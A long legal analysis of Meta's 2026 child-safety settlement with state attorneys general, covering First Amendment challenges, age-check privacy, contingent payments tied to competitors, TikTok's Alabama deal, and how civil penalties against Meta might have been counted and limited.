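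Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes a milder view in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). He calls the settlement a "10-year experiment" and mostly reports other people's criticisms of it. One is "regulatory capture via litigation", the idea that Meta has used a lawsuit against itself to shape the rules for its whole industry.

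### What a legislature could have required

Judges apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of what the speech is about. The state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test. A content-neutral law usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes how courts have applied these tests to recent state laws, several of which closely resemble terms in the settlement.

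The content terms would be the hardest to defend if they were legislation. Meta promised to limit teenagers' exposure to several kinds of posts, including those about gambling and "risky stunts". A Texas law required platforms to keep minors from seeing material that promotes self-harm, substance abuse or bullying. A federal judge called that requirement "as content based as it gets" and blocked it. The appeal court kept it blocked, but on the ground that federal law overrode it. Kosseff adds that rules about drugs or eating disorders can hide educational material from teenagers.

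Meta already had these content rules, but the states can now enforce them. EFF (2026) notes that Meta has used its policy on restricted goods to justify removing information about abortion medication, and has applied its nudity policy inconsistently to posts about breast cancer and self-examination. An attorney general who dislikes such posts could threaten to sue Meta for leaving them up. Because the agreement defines unsuitable content largely by Meta's own policies, the state would have to argue that Meta had misapplied them, which may not be difficult where Meta has been inconsistent.

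Kosseff's best example is the settlement's requirement that Meta hide like counts from teenagers by default. In 2025, a year before California signed the settlement, the Ninth Circuit blocked a similar provision in a California law, reasoning that the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. New Mexico's Judge Biedscheid ordered the same change in August, so an appeal there could produce another ruling on the issue.

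The law on time limits is less clear. Virginia passed a law limiting minors to an hour a day on each service unless a parent changes the limit. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny because the law exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, shopping or games, and so favoured some subjects over others. A legislature could try to avoid strict scrutiny by leaving out the exemptions.

Florida's ban on accounts for children under 14 is harsher, but the Eleventh Circuit applied only intermediate scrutiny and concluded in 2025 that the ban was probably constitutional. The judges noted that the law covers only platforms with addictive features and does not restrict anyone over 15. If a state can keep a 13-year-old off Instagram, it can probably justify a two-hour limit for that child. The same reasoning gives less support to a limit for a 17-year-old.

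Other appeals have favoured the states. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to Ohio's parental-consent law, though the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while litigation continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Kosseff quotes Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, who wrote that a legislature could not have required most of the settlement's features "without running straight into the First Amendment". That is fair for the content rules and like counts. It is too confident about time limits, because appeal courts have been more receptive to laws restricting minors' access than the many trial judges who have blocked them.

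### Whether Meta's feeds are still an editor's work

Kosseff also argues that the content standards intrude on Meta's editorial rights, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The Court did not decide how strictly judges should review laws that interfere with those rights.

Weiland (2026) replies in *No, the Meta Settlement Isn't a First Amendment Problem* that Meta no longer behaves much like an editor. In *Moody*, the Court left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The factual record in that case dates from 2021, and Meta has since relied more on personalised ranking. In 2025 it ended its American partnerships with outside fact-checkers and stopped demoting posts that only might break its rules. In March 2026 it announced that it would use AI more widely in moderation. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had suggested in *Moody*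 that handing moderation decisions to AI could weaken the link to a human editor's judgement.

Trial courts in the District of Columbia and New York relied on that gap when they let cases against Meta and TikTok proceed. But a Florida trial judge, reconsidering one of the laws at issue in *Moody*, held that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation" by people and algorithms.

Weiland's argument best supports the optional feed that shows posts in date order, since that term replaces personalised ranking. It gives weaker support to the rules on nudity, gambling and stunts, because those are written standards that Meta applies to everyone's posts, and *Moody* protected that kind of judgement. The argument also does not address users' own rights to speak and to read.

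### What Meta could agree to, and what it could not

Meta could have challenged a statute containing these terms on First Amendment grounds, but it gave up those defences by agreeing to the terms, as EFF points out. Defenders of the settlement see nothing wrong with this. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Laura Marquez-Garrett of the Social Media Victims Law Center as saying, "Private parties can do what they want."

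The states are not private parties, but the Supreme Court has accepted much of the principle. In *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986), it held that a consent judgment may give broader relief than a court could order after a trial. The terms must resolve a genuine dispute, fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the purposes of the law behind it. The states' complaint included like counts and endless feeds from the beginning.

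Kosseff replies that Meta did not consent freely, because it faced penalties it had put at up to $1.4 trillion. He compares the settlement to a 2024 Supreme Court case in which New York's financial regulator allegedly threatened companies for doing business with the National Rifle Association. The Court held unanimously that officials may criticise views they dislike but may not use state power to punish or suppress them. He gives little weight to the clause in which Meta and the states declare that nobody acted under duress.

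The comparison has limits because the New York regulator allegedly pressed outside companies over a group's advocacy, whereas the states sued Meta over its own conduct, and a judge found enough evidence for a trial. Every defendant that settles is trying to avoid a worse result. Weiland warns that treating settlements as jawboning would turn consumer cases into free-speech cases that states would lose. Weiland cites as precedent *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court used the First Amendment to strike down limits on using doctors' prescription records to market drugs.

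This is a good reply to the claim that the whole settlement is unconstitutional. But some terms cover features that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had already removed from the unfairness claim. Much of the states' bargaining power over those features came from other parts of the case, which makes Kosseff's complaint about an "end run" around the Constitution more persuasive.

Meta also cannot give up the rights of its millions of users, Kosseff argues. The court in *Cleveland* likewise held that parties to a consent judgment cannot dispose of the claims of people who did not agree to it. But Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Jackson it was unclear whether even users whom the settlement directly censors have "any legal recourse".

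A user would probably have to sue the attorneys general, since the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that users who blamed federal officials for platforms' moderation decisions could not sue, because they had not shown that the officials caused their injuries. A teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight would have better evidence of causation, because a court order requires the lockout. But a judge might still refuse to hear the case, because Meta could keep the rule voluntarily even if the teenager won.

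### Age checks and anonymity

The age checks apply to every Facebook and Instagram user in the settling states, including adults. EFF objects that adults get no new privacy protections or controls in return. Kosseff relies on the right to speak anonymously, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1960 in a case about unsigned leaflets. An age check does not have to reveal a name, since software can estimate age from a face or from account activity. But a person who submits a face scan or an identity document has to trust whoever receives it.

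The agreement tells Meta to delete data collected solely for age checks, but the wording leaves gaps:

- After Meta has determined a user's age status, it must delete the data in "a reasonable period of time", which the agreement does not define.
- Meta can keep records of the method a user went through for as long as it needs them to detect cheating. A 90-day deadline for deleting them starts only after that.
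- The deletion rules do not cover the result of the check, such as "teen" or "adult".
- Meta may use the retained records for another purpose if the law requires it, which could include answering a court order.

Meta must also monitor accounts it has classified as adult for signs that the owner is a teenager. An adult it suspects of being a teenager can refuse another age check but will then face the teenage restrictions. Users whom Meta misclassifies can appeal, and the agreement requires a "timely" decision but sets no deadline. EFF is unsure what will happen to existing users who refuse a check. It suggests that Meta might treat a Facebook account more than 18 years old as proof that its owner is an adult.

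In its first statement on the deal, EFF warned that states could use the data in criminal investigations of abortion or gender-affirming care. The attorneys general did not promise that states wouldn't do this. The risk existed before the settlement. In 2022, Nebraska police used a warrant to obtain a mother and daughter's Facebook messages about an abortion. The settlement increases the risk by requiring Meta to collect and keep more information about users.

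The states' best precedent on age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain commercial websites that distribute sexual material to check visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to see that material and the burden on adults was incidental. That reasoning is harder to apply to Instagram, where most posts are lawful for a 15-year-old to read. In two earlier cases about online material, the Court applied strict scrutiny to laws that burdened adults' access.

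Some privacy groups condemned the deal, but EPIC credited the attorneys general, advocates and families with making Meta answer for its design, while calling for more action on the company's data practices. EFF would prefer optional tools for people of all ages, such as time limits and chronological feeds, which would require no age checks. But optional tools would probably help far fewer teenagers than the settlement would, since only about one in 600 turned on Instagram's prompt to take a break.

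### Rules without a vote or a comment period

Keller's objection would remain even if every term were constitutional. She calls the settlements "backroom deals" that give affected users, including children, no meaningful chance to challenge them. A legislature would have debated the two-hour limit in public. Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's settlement on the day she received it, while some other law-enforcement settlements allow more public participation. The US Justice Department must normally give the public 60 days to comment before a court approves a civil antitrust settlement, and the FTC usually takes comments for 30 days on its own consent agreements.

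Her approval shows that someone independent did review the terms. But she applied a lenient test, and the process moved so quickly that users had little opportunity to object. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the terms respect users' rights.

Supporters of state action can also point out that Congress has debated children's online safety for years without passing a comprehensive law. Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) describes one obstacle. A Senate committee's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable steps to reduce harm from endless scrolling and recommendations, but the version the House passed would not.

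Platformer argued that late-night notifications should be "a matter for Congress, not the social media cartel". Nearly all state attorneys general also urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors about two months after the settlement, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. Congress's inaction explains why states sued, but it does not give them powers that the Constitution withholds.

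### Paying states to bind rivals

The states can collect about $5 billion more from Meta if its competitors accept similar limits and the richer ones also pay. Keller describes this as a company paying officials "a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors", and says she has found no precedent for it. The money goes to the states, not to officials personally, but it could still distort their decisions. An attorney general deciding whether to sue YouTube should consider the evidence against the company, but this agreement adds a reason to consider the state's share of Meta's money as well.

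In Calvert's view, Google and TikTok are under pressure to pay and change their products now, or risk lawsuits later while Meta presents itself as the industry's leader on safety. The privacy lawyer Philip Yannella told Fortune that the settlement's structure was savvy tactical lawyering.

The 1998 tobacco settlement is a partial precedent. Cigarette makers that signed it could reduce their annual payments if they lost market share to companies that had not signed and an economic consultant found that the settlement was a significant cause. The first two percentage points of lost share did not count, and each further point cut payments by 3%, up to a threshold. A loss of eight points, for example, could cut payments by 18%.

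A state could protect its settlement payments by passing and diligently enforcing a law on cigarette companies that had not joined the settlement. The model law required these companies either to join or to deposit a sum in escrow for each cigarette sold, where the money could stay for 25 years to cover the state's future claims. All 46 states passed such laws. A state that failed to enforce its law could lose up to a full year's payment, and in 2013 arbitrators found that six states had not diligently enforced theirs in 2003.

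States have tied their settlement money to burdens on a defendant's competitors before, and some had more to lose than they do now. A state could lose a whole year's tobacco settlement money, while Meta's contingent payments make up about 29% of the maximum total.

Keller's statement is still true as worded. The tobacco clause threatened states with a loss, whereas Meta offers them a bonus. The model law required companies that had not signed to set money aside, but not to adopt the signers' marketing restrictions. Legislatures also had to pass it, so voters could see who was responsible and companies could challenge it in court. Under Meta's agreement, an attorney general can meet the conditions through further private settlements.

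### TikTok's settlement with Alabama

TikTok used a different incentive a month later. Alabama had sued the company in 2025, alleging that its recommendation algorithm was addictive and that TikTok knew the algorithm harmed children. The two sides settled on Friday 25 September 2026, just before trial.

TikTok agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it, according to Keller. *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026* (Everett, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a lower minimum of $100 million, due within 45 days. By Keller's figures, Alabama, which has about 5.2 million residents, is guaranteed about $22 per person and could receive about $58.

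Meta's conditional payments depend on what happens to other companies, while TikTok's depend on what other states do about TikTok. Defendants have always wanted more states to sign, and lead states have long helped to recruit them. But up to $183.8 million for Alabama now depends on whether other states give up their claims, so those states should be cautious if Alabama recommends the deal. Keller thinks the arrangement takes companies' use of government power "to a new level".

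The main restrictions in TikTok's Alabama settlement resemble Meta's, and some of the language is identical. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* lists a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6am, pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, a ban on cosmetic filters and an optional feed without personalisation. Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal* also lists age verification. These rules protect only teenagers in Alabama, and Keller considers TikTok's commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's.

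The differences could also affect Meta, because Alabama signed both agreements. TikTok's limits are looser than the one-hour cap and longer night block that Alabama would need to collect Meta's contingent money. If TikTok's rules on time limits, age checks or auditing turn out to be weaker than Meta's current ones, Meta can require Alabama to loosen Meta's rules to match.

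## How civil penalties are counted and what limits them

Florida's attorney general thinks the states settled for a small fraction of what their claims against Meta were worth, while Kosseff thinks the threat of $1.4 trillion in penalties left Meta without a free choice about settling. Both arguments depend on what a court would have ordered. The figures proposed before the trial ranged from $4 million to $1.4 trillion, mostly because of a disagreement about what counts as one violation.

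### The formula and the statutory maximums

Courts calculate a civil penalty by multiplying the number of violations by an amount per violation, which the judge chooses, up to the statutory maximum. The four states that tried their consumer claims in Oakland have very different maximums.

| State | Maximum per violation | Rule that affects the total |
|---|---|---|
| California | $2,500 under each of two laws, on unfair competition and false advertising | A court can impose both penalties for the same conduct |
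| Colorado | $20,000 | Each consumer or transaction involved is a separate violation |
| Kentucky | $2,000 | The violation must be wilful |
| New Jersey | $10,000 for the first, $20,000 for each later one | Later violations cost twice as much |

Until 2019, Colorado's maximum penalty was $2,000 per violation, and penalties for a related series of violations could not exceed $500,000 in total. The legislature then raised the maximum to $20,000 and removed the limit on the total. The number of violations hardly matters in a large case when the total is limited, but none of the four laws now has such a limit.

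Under COPPA, the FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, a figure it set in 2025, but a state cannot seek civil penalties. A state can ask for an order enforcing the law, for damages or restitution on behalf of its residents, and for "other relief as the court may consider to be appropriate". Meta argued that these remedies did not include disgorgement, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The 29 states could therefore ask her to take away whatever Meta had earned from children's data.

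The two remedies can produce very different sums. The states alleged that Meta had received 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram. If every report were a proven violation, the FTC could in theory seek $58 billion. If a state instead claimed $270 per account, the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user according to a Meta email, the total would be about $300 million. In practice, the FTC has settled for far less than the maximum. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $275 million, then the largest COPPA penalty.

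No court had put a value on children's data after a contested trial. The Oakland trial was the first on a COPPA claim, according to *Meta faces pivotal US trial in Oakland after bruising year in court* (Dinzeo, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers was to decide that claim without the advisory jury.

### Why the count decides the total

A hypothetical company makes 20 misleading statements about the safety of its app. In one state, 400,000 teenagers have accounts, and each opens the app 1,000 times in a year. A judge sets the penalty at $2,500 per violation.

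| What counts as one violation | Violation count | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 20 | $50,000 |
| Each teenage account | 400,000 | $1 billion |
| Each month that an account is in use | 4.8 million | $12 billion |
| Each visit | 400 million | $1 trillion |

The company's conduct is the same in every row of the table. A court could also multiply the number of statements by the number of accounts, as a New Mexico jury did in the privacy case, which would bring the total to $20 billion. Lawmakers did not set the penalty per violation with such counts in mind. California's courts were already applying the $2,500 maximum in the early 1970s, when a typical case might concern door-to-door sales.

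Even a count of teenage accounts depends on the dates chosen. According to evidence before New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, the number of 13- to 17-year-olds in the state who used Instagram each month ranged from about 135,000 to just over 250,000 between 2018 and 2024. A state could count the users in one month, average the monthly counts, or try to count everyone who used Instagram as a teenager at any point in those years.

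Limitation periods also reduce the count by excluding older conduct. Colorado's consumer law and California's false advertising law reach back three years, and California's unfair competition law reaches back four. Meta and the states signed agreements in 2021 and 2023 that paused the limitation periods. Meta still argued that some statements from 2018, 2020 and 2021 were too old in certain states, but Gonzalez Rogers would not exclude them before trial because Meta had not explained which ones fell outside the periods.

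### The dispute before the Oakland trial

At a hearing in May 2026, Gonzalez Rogers expressed concern that the states had not said how much money they wanted, Atkins reported. At another hearing in June, the states said they would estimate how many teenagers and other young users Meta's conduct had affected, use that estimate to calculate the number of violations, and multiply that number by the penalty amounts in state law.

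The four states filed their calculations under seal, so the public first learned the total from Meta. On 6 July the company told the court that the states were seeking $1.4 trillion, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Says States Seek $1.4 Trillion in Penalties* (2026). Meta's market value was about $1.5 trillion.

The June order describes how Carl Saba, one of the states' experts, calculated disgorgement. He sorted users by how long they had spent on Meta's platforms as teenagers, using six thresholds that ranged from an average of more than half an hour a day in a given month to more than five hours. He then estimated Meta's advertising profits from the users above each threshold. The states evidently used a similar threshold for penalties, because the $1.4 trillion figure was based on teenagers who averaged more than 30 minutes a day, according to Dinzeo (2026), in *US states say $1.4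 trillion Meta penalty unlikely*.

According to JURIST's *Meta says state AGs seek $1.4T over youth safety claims* (2026), Meta argued that each penalty must correspond to a "separate, affirmative act" of wrongdoing, but that the states had multiplied the number of teenage users by the maximum fine. Meta also said the states had included teenagers whether or not they had encountered the features at issue, counted some users twice, and contradicted their own experts' reports.

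In *The Trillion-Dollar Lawsuit Against Meta Doesn't Compute* (2026), Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, gave more details from Meta's filing. He wrote that the states charged Meta for every month in which a teenager passed the threshold, and that one version counted anyone who merely held an account. He objected that the states treated use of the apps as proof of deception, without showing that any particular teenager had seen or believed Meta's statements. Loesel opposes the lawsuit, and the states' reply is not public, but his description of monthly counting fits the size of the total.

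Even at Colorado's maximum of $20,000 per violation, the highest of the four states, $1.4 trillion in penalties would require 70 million violations. The four states have only about 60 million residents of all ages, so the calculation must have counted many teenagers repeatedly. Disgorgement cannot explain much of the total, because Meta's worldwide profit in 2025 was $60.5 billion, and even 20 years at that rate would produce only $1.2 trillion. JURIST describes the $1.4 trillion as a combination of penalties and disgorgement, while Dinzeo later called it disgorgement alone.

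Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, accused Meta of publicising the number to make the case look unreasonable, and told reporters, "we are not asking for $1.4tn dollars", according to Verdict. But the figure came from an initial calculation that the states themselves had submitted, Ruwitch reported. On 17 July the states told Gonzalez Rogers they were unlikely to seek that much, but still wanted to be able to show the advisory jury the calculation as one option.

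At a Friday hearing, probably the same one, Gonzalez Rogers called the states' $1.4 trillion figure "unreasonable" and said Meta's estimate of $4 million was "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*.

Meta's figure is what one might expect if violations were counted by statement. The states planned to present 51 alleged misrepresentations to the jury. If each counted as one violation in each of the four states, the penalty at the highest available rates would be about $2.4 million. Meta may have used a longer list or a slightly different method, but counting by teenager could not have produced a figure near $4 million.

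The states gave their lower figure on Thursday 13 August, five days before the trial, when they told the judge that $200 billion was a more likely outcome, according to MLex's *Bejar can testify in Meta trial, US judge says*. This is presumably the $193 billion that California's lawyer gave the court, rounded up, and it may have come from one of the stricter thresholds. When reporters asked Bonta what the right amount was, he noted that Meta's revenue the previous year was $200 billion and said "maybe that amount would be appropriate. Maybe more. Maybe less". A year's revenue can help judge whether a penalty would hurt, but it is unrelated to the number of violations.

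The simplest count is one violation per teenager. About 3.8 million people aged 13 to 17 live in the four states, so at the highest rates and under both California laws, Meta would owe roughly $32 billion. Counting only teenagers who use Meta's apps would lower that total, and including people who have since turned 18 would raise it. The states' reduced demand of $200 billion is about six times the $32 billion, and Meta's figure of $4 million is about one eight-thousandth of it.

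### How California courts count violations

California's statutes do not define a violation, so the state's judges have decided case by case how to count violations. In 1973, in a case involving a company that sold encyclopaedias door to door, the state's Supreme Court held that the count depends on how many people heard the misrepresentations, even if a salesman told each of them several lies. Six years later, an appeal court ruled on newspaper advertisements. It allowed one violation for publication plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it, but refused to count every copy the newspaper circulated.

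Judges have also used other units if a count of people would give an absurd result. The online retailer Overstock showed misleading price comparisons to a huge number of shoppers over several years. The trial judge counted the days on which it did so, and in 2017 an appeal court upheld the resulting penalty of $6.8 million.

The best recent guide is California's case against Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over pelvic mesh, a synthetic implant that surgeons use to treat incontinence and prolapse. In 2020, after a trial without a jury, a San Diego judge found that the companies had misled doctors and patients by omitting serious risks, including chronic pain, from their instructions and marketing.

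The judge counted how many times the companies had circulated deceptive messages, including in the instructions supplied with the devices, printed marketing material and conversations between sales staff and doctors. He found 153,351 violations of the unfair competition law and 121,844 of the false advertising law. He set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million.

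In 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld most of the penalty. It held that the state did not have to prove that each message had misled someone or led to an injury. But the court removed about $42 million for the conversations with doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the sales staff had said in each one. That left a penalty of $302 million.

This decision would have caused problems for both sides in Oakland. Meta wanted one penalty for each wrongful act, which might have limited the count to a few dozen public statements, but the companies in the mesh case paid separately for each copy of the same misleading document. Colorado's law is even less favourable to Meta because it requires a separate count for each consumer involved.

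The states, by contrast, could show how many teenagers had used Instagram but not how many had received a particular reassurance from Meta. Antigone Davis's 2021 Senate testimony reached some parents and probably very few 14-year-olds. A judge who struck out penalties for sales conversations because nobody knew what had been said in them might also reject penalties for teenagers whom nobody could connect to a statement. The states' monthly count is weaker still, since a teenager who uses Instagram for another month may not have heard anything new from the company.

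The unfairness claim gave the states a better reason to count users, because a teenager can encounter an unfair design without reading any statement about it. But Gonzalez Rogers had narrowed that claim to appearance filters, time-limit tools and multiple accounts. The states would have had to estimate how many teenagers those features affected, and a teenager who spent half an hour a day on Instagram may not have used an appearance filter or opened a second account.

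### What judges consider when setting the sum

A judge who accepts a high count can still order a moderate penalty by choosing a low sum. At $10 each, for example, 70 million violations would cost $700 million. California law lists factors for the judge to consider, including:

- how serious the misconduct was;
- how many violations there were;
- how persistent the misconduct was and how long it lasted;
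- whether the defendant acted wilfully;
- the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth.

The federal statute on FTC penalties has a similar list and adds the defendant's history of such conduct and the penalty's effect on its ability to stay in business. *Meta faces a $1.4 trillion threat* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Eric Goldman as saying that the largest figure amounted to asking Meta "to turn in the keys and walk away". A judge applying any of these factors would have struggled to justify that result.

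It is harder to decide what to compare the penalty with. Teenagers on Instagram bring in less than 1% of Meta's revenue, or under $2 billion a year, so a $200 billion penalty would exceed 100 years of that income. Although Goldman is generally critical of such lawsuits, he thought this was the wrong comparison because the case was about the harm Meta had caused. Meta replied that the states could not prove the harm and were chasing "an outlandish payout". The states' evidence from internal memos and emails would also have mattered, because showing that executives knew about compulsive use supports a higher penalty per violation, even if it doesn't increase the number of violations.

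### Constitutional limits

The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines", and the Supreme Court explained the test for excessiveness in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without filing the report the law required. The money was lawful and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt, but the government wanted to keep all of it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this would be unconstitutional because the forfeiture was "grossly disproportional" to the seriousness of the offence. The maximum fine for his offence under federal sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

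That test also applies to penalties under state law and to civil penalties that are at least partly punitive. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause protects corporations, though lower courts have applied it to them. The test still allows large penalties. The Court stressed that legislatures are mainly responsible for deciding how severely to punish an offence, which helps a state that stays within its statutory maximum.

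California's Supreme Court looks at four factors when it reviews a penalty: the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, penalties under similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. In the mesh case, the Court of Appeal found the $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson acceptable. The penalty was less than half of 1% of the company's net worth of about $70 billion.

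Meta relied on a separate limit under the Due Process Clause. In 1919 the Supreme Court held that a statutory penalty is unconstitutional if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The Court nevertheless upheld the penalty in that case, which required a railway to pay $75 to each passenger it had overcharged by 66 cents, more than a hundred times the overcharge. It reasoned that a penalty serves the public, so it does not have to match a private loss.

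In modern cases, unlike the railway's, judges must decide whether to examine each penalty or the total. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit heard the case of ViSalus, a marketing company that had made 1.85 million unlawful automated calls. At the statutory minimum of $500 per call, it owed $925 million. The court held that a total can be unconstitutional even when the amount for each call is acceptable, and told the trial judge to reconsider. The award was damages for private plaintiffs, but it would be hard to limit the court's reasoning to private cases.

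Colorado's Supreme Court had taken the opposite approach to excessive fines three years earlier. A motel had failed to carry workers' compensation insurance, and its daily fines had grown to $841,200. The court held that judges should compare each day's fine with that day's offence. By that reasoning, a company that commits a million violations cannot object to a large total if each penalty is fair. Colorado's lawyers could have made that argument in Oakland, but Gonzalez Rogers had to follow the Ninth Circuit on due process.

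Meta also argued that the demand was unprecedented in consumer protection, noting that the 1998 tobacco settlement involved about $206 billion. This is a good argument against $1.4 trillion but a weaker one against $200 billion. The comparison still favours Meta somewhat, because the tobacco money came from several companies over decades, for products that had killed many of their users. Loesel uses the example of BP, which paid about $65 billion in total after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Even the FTC's $5 billion penalty against Meta in 2019 was almost 20 times the previous record for privacy or data security, according to *Meta's $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

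Johnson & Johnson also argued to the US Supreme Court that the penalty violated its constitutional right to fair notice, because California lets judges choose how to count violations after the event. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2023. That refusal sets no precedent, so Meta could have raised the same objection on appeal. The argument has some merit, since a company cannot estimate its exposure if the same conduct could count as 20 violations or 400 million.

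### Who decides the amount

In federal court, the Seventh Amendment gives defendants a right to a jury on whether they owe a civil penalty, but not on how much. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Tull v. United States* (1987), a case against a property developer who had filled in wetlands in Virginia. The government asked for more than $22 million, and the trial judge imposed $325,000. The Court held that a jury should have decided whether the developer broke the law, but that the judge could set the penalty because Congress had left that calculation to judges.

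The Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury trial does not bind state courts, so states differ on who decides penalties. In New Mexico's child-safety case, a jury decided both the number of violations and the amount of the penalty. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges decide every issue in penalty cases under the state's two consumer laws.

Meta could have invoked *Tull* to ask for a binding jury verdict on liability for the penalties. But its lawyers agreed at a conference in May that "everything is equitable", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The jury was therefore only advisory. This was probably a sensible choice for a company worried about angry jurors.

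Meta then asked Gonzalez Rogers to set any payment without the jury's advice and to ban specific dollar figures while jurors were considering liability. The states wanted the option of showing jurors the $1.4 trillion calculation. Although the states had said they were unlikely to seek the full amount, the request made tactical sense because a very high opening figure can make a lower but still very large one look moderate.

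### Why the uncertainty encouraged a settlement

Gonzalez Rogers had rejected both extremes, but the possible penalties still ranged from tens of millions of dollars to perhaps $200 billion. Neither side could predict how she would count violations, a choice that would have mattered more than almost any testimony about Meta's conduct.

Even a small chance of the highest award was expensive for Meta. A 6% chance of paying $200 billion has an expected cost of $12 billion, which is about what the company guaranteed in the settlement. The comparison is rough because the settlement also resolved claims that were not on trial, and an appeals court might have reduced the award.

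Meta would still have been in danger during an appeal, because it would normally have had to post security for the whole judgment. It had just over $90 billion in cash and securities, less than half of $200 billion. The oil company Texaco faced this problem in 1985, when a jury ordered it to pay a rival, Pennzoil, $10.5 billion. Texaco could not post security for that amount, filed for bankruptcy during its appeal, and then settled for $3 billion. A judge can accept security for less than the full judgment, but Meta had no guarantee that Gonzalez Rogers would.

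The states also had reasons to compromise. If the judge had counted by statement, they would have won a few million dollars after years of work. If she had counted by teenager without good evidence of who had received Meta's assurances, the Ninth Circuit might have struck out most of the penalty, as the California court did with the sales conversations. A larger award would also have given Meta better constitutional arguments.

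A state that settles can still give up a much larger award. In 2019, 41 states and the District of Columbia settled their pelvic-mesh claims against Johnson & Johnson for about $117 million. California refused to join them and won $302 million in a lawsuit that lasted from 2016 to 2023.

The BP case shows how a ruling on the count can help the parties agree. Federal law allowed a penalty of up to $4,300 for each barrel of oil spilled. The government said the company had spilled 4.2 million barrels, and BP said 2.45 million. In January 2015 the judge put the figure at 3.19 million, which made the maximum penalty about $13.7 billion. Less than six months later, BP agreed to pay $5.5 billion. Meta and the states settled without such a ruling, so neither side knew the maximum penalty when they agreed on an amount.

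Meta also had a reason to hesitate to pay the states, because doing so might encourage parents and school districts to ask for more. Benjamin Zipursky, a law professor at Fordham University, said in OPB's *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids* (2026) that the company could not simply "write a check", because it faced "a potentially endless list of people going forward". But parents and school districts generally have to prove their own losses, and most cannot multiply a statutory penalty by the number of teenagers in a state.

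## What must be proved about harm to teenagers, and what research shows

A parent who sues Meta has to prove that its apps injured a particular child, but a state that sues for deception can win without proving any injury. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and that disagreement could defeat some of the lawsuits that require proof of injury while barely affecting the deception cases.

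### What each claim requires

| Claim | Must the plaintiff prove injury? | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | No | The company's statements or silence were likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them |
| COPPA | No | A company covered by the act collected a child's data without notice to parents and their consent |
| Unfairness | Usually, though likely injury can be enough | The practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid |
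| Public nuisance | Yes, to the public | The company's conduct contributed substantially to harm across a community |
| Negligence | Yes, to the plaintiff | The company's carelessness contributed substantially to this person's injury or this school district's costs |

On the deception claim, a court could have found Meta's published bullying figures misleading without asking whether the bullying made anyone ill. The claim about Meta's denials of addictiveness depends more on the science, because a state has to show that the denials were untrue or misleading. Judge Gonzalez Rogers read them as denials that Meta designed for harmful compulsive use, so the states needed evidence of compulsion, but not of depression or any other illness. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited internal documents, including a 2023 presentation in which 56% of the Instagram teenagers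 surveyed said they found it difficult to manage their time on social media.

COPPA requires even less. A state can sue if it has reason to believe that a violation has threatened or harmed its residents' interests. Meta argued that the 29 states had not met that condition. The judge disagreed, because an expert had found that Meta had disabled accounts in each of those states because their users were underage.

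The unfairness claim was the states' most vulnerable. Meta argued that they had too little evidence that its time-limit tools, multiple accounts and appearance filters harmed anyone. Gonzalez Rogers sent the issue to trial in a few lines, citing evidence that the design of Meta's platforms harmed teenagers by causing compulsive use. That evidence supports the claim about time-limit tools better than the claim about filters, which the states had criticized mainly for their effect on body image.

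Causation can also become an issue again when a court decides what a company must pay. Under Minnesota law, for example, a state seeking restitution has to link consumers' losses to the company's conduct, while a state seeking disgorgement has to link the company's profits to that conduct instead. Meta argued that the states' expert had not shown that teenagers would have stayed away if the company had behaved differently, and the judge left that argument for trial.

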